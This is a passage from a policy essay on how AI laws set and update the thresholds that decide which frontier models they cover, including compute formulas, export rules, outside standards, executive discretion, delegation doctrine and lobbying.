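The formula keeps the threshold at a constant distance from the largest run, and roughly limits how many models the law covers. It does not hold capability constant. If the largest run grows by a factor m each year and efficiency by a factor g, a new model as good as today's best falls below the threshold after

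t = ln(1/k) ÷ ln(m × g)

years. With k = 0.1, m = 4 and g = 6, that is about nine months. Lowering k to 0.01 extends it to about 17 months, and also brings in many more models from the start. If the largest run stopped growing because developers relied on better algorithms instead, m would be 1 and the threshold would stay at 10^25. With k = 0.1, a model as good as today's best would then drop out after about 15 months.

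One company could also move the threshold for everyone. If it trained a single model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would jump from 10^25 to 10^26, and would no longer cover a rival's model trained with 5 × 10^25 or the company's own smaller models. Basing the threshold on the median of the largest runs at the five biggest developers would make this harder. Developers would have to report their computing totals in confidence, and the regulator would have to announce each year's threshold in advance so that companies could plan.

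A legislature that cared about a fixed level of capability would want the threshold to fall as efficiency improves. But it would have to write a rate of improvement into the law, and small errors in that rate compound. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell 2.5-fold a year would be about 14 times higher after three years than one that fell sixfold a year.

The US government briefly tied an export control to the best openly available models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published, if their training took more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in withholding a model when foreigners could download a better one.

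As open models improved, the control would therefore have stopped covering more closed models without officials having to change the threshold. It kept the advantage of restricted models over freely available ones constant. This suits export law, which aims to deny something to a rival, but would work badly in a safety law. If an open model could help someone make a pathogen, a testing duty tied to open models in this way would exempt every closed model with the same ability.

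The rule also depended on a judgment about which of two models was more powerful. One model may be better at programming and another at biology, and anyone comparing them under the rule would have to decide which ability counts. A foreign company could have loosened the American control by publishing a very good model. The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule, so nobody found out how such problems would be handled. A new administration can rescind a rule even if a formula spares officials from revising a number in it.

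### Outside standards and expiry dates

Legislators can leave the details to a document that someone else maintains. California's SB 53 does this for one duty, incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as California's requirements, and a developer can then meet its state duty by following the federal rule.

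The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models based on dangerous capabilities, and a process for updating it. That office has technical staff that a legislature lacks, but it would consult the private sector, which would give companies a part in deciding whom the law covers.

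A law that refers to an outside standard has to specify whether it means only the current edition or later ones too. US federal regulations that adopt an outside standard generally adopt only the edition the government has approved, so an agency must act again to adopt a new one. If a law instead followed every new edition, whoever writes the standard could extend the law to new companies without any public official agreeing. For example, if a law had followed METR's test in this way, it would have changed in January 2026, when METR revised the test and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than half.

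An expiry date forces a decision only if someone with influence would lose from the lapse. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Developers who wanted to keep that protection would have to go back to Congress, which could ask for something in return. But until the three years were up, states could not use laws on model development to close gaps in the federal definition. By then, at the sixfold yearly rate, a developer could match today's best model with 1/216 of the compute.

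An expiry date does not guarantee that a legislature will reconsider the law, either. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind most US controls on civilian technology, lapsed in August 2001. Presidents kept the controls in place under emergency powers that they renewed every year, until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. During those 17 years, officials kept revising the performance limits for computers without the new mandate that the expiry date was supposed to require.

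### Decisions about one model at a time

Officials can also decide case by case which models to restrict. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the government was in practice licensing models.

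Companies cannot look up the test for this system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had already described secret safety measures and complaints from lawmakers that the strategy was "ad-hoc".

This approach lets officials examine what a particular model does and act within days, whatever its training compute. Because developers do not know the threshold, they cannot design a model to fall just below it. But honest developers cannot tell whether officials will allow them to release their next model. Competitors cannot check that officials treat similar models alike, and researchers cannot count the dangerous models that officials missed. Hashim and colleagues accept that the executive branch can move very quickly, but they consider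 it too "capricious" to rely on.

Officials can exercise such discretion more easily under export law, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. That exemption may be reasonable when officials are blocking a shipment of weapons parts, but it is harder to justify when they are deciding whether a company may release a product with millions of potential domestic users.

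Officials can exercise discretion openly. When the European Commission designates a model below 10^25 operations, it has to apply published criteria, and the developer can later ask for a reassessment. California's November report would also give officials discretion, including the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A fixed threshold is of little use in an emergency, because the decision then depends on what the model is doing. Officials have time to set a general rule for routine questions, such as whether a company must publish a safety framework.

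### Legal limits on delegation

Legislatures cannot delegate every change to a law. Under the EU's treaties, a delegated act may change only a law's "non-essential elements". A delegated act could probably change the compute threshold, since the AI Act already states the threshold's purpose and the grounds for changing it, but it could not extend the duties for general-purpose models to all software.

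In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission uses estimates from a private company to set the percentage of revenue that telephone companies must pay into the fund. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3, partly because the Commission kept the final decision. An agency that adjusted a compute threshold every year, with advice from a body such as METR, would be doing something quite similar.

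The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes makes the wording of such a power more important. If Congress covered "highly capable models" without defining the phrase, judges would decide what it meant, and an agency's updated interpretation would carry much less weight than it once did. If Congress instead covered models above "a quantity of training compute set by the Secretary", and stated which dangers the Secretary should consider, it would be openly delegating the choice, which the Court said in the same decision that it may do. Judges would still check that the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons. They might also demand clearer authorization if the agency used that power to cover a large part of the software industry.

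Another 2024 decision, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, lets a company challenge a federal regulation within six years of being harmed by it, even if the regulation is much older. A startup founded in 2035 could sue over a threshold set in 2027. Frequent updates would give companies more rules to challenge.

Congress also cannot copy the European procedure exactly. The European Parliament can cancel an executive decision on its own, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber of Congress cannot. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, and the President can veto it. If a resolution under the Congressional Review Act succeeds, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" without new legislation. Rejecting one proposed threshold could therefore make it hard for the agency to propose another.

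These decisions concern federal agencies. California's courts follow their own doctrine and have long accepted regulations that fill in a statute when the legislature has clearly granted the power to write them. The Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53 was removed because of political opposition, and the legislature could restore it.

### Certainty and lobbying

Developers object that they cannot plan around a threshold that may move. They reserve chips and design training runs months in advance, and a change halfway through could impose duties they had not budgeted for. A regulator can reduce the problem by applying each new threshold only to training runs that start after a set date. This gives developers a reason to start large runs just before that date, though few could bring one forward by more than a few months. A fixed threshold would be easier to plan around, but that certainty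 has limited value if the threshold covers the wrong models.

One objection to letting an agency update a definition is that elected legislators should decide whom a law covers. Legislators can keep the main decision by writing a range into the statute. For example, they might let an agency set the threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, to cover models that could materially help with a biological attack. The agency could then lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but covering a hobbyist's model trained with 10^21 operations would require a new law.

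Every revision also gives companies another chance to lobby. Agency consultations attract less attention than votes in a legislature, and large companies can afford to take part in all of them. When the US government raised its export limit for computers in 2002, it relied on a forecast from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

But companies lobby over the original statute too. Before passing SB 53, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the resulting rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Companies would also have lobbied an agency with the power to revise the definition of an incident, but the agency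 could have started work in July, when OpenAI disclosed the hack, whereas AB 1 cannot move forward until January.
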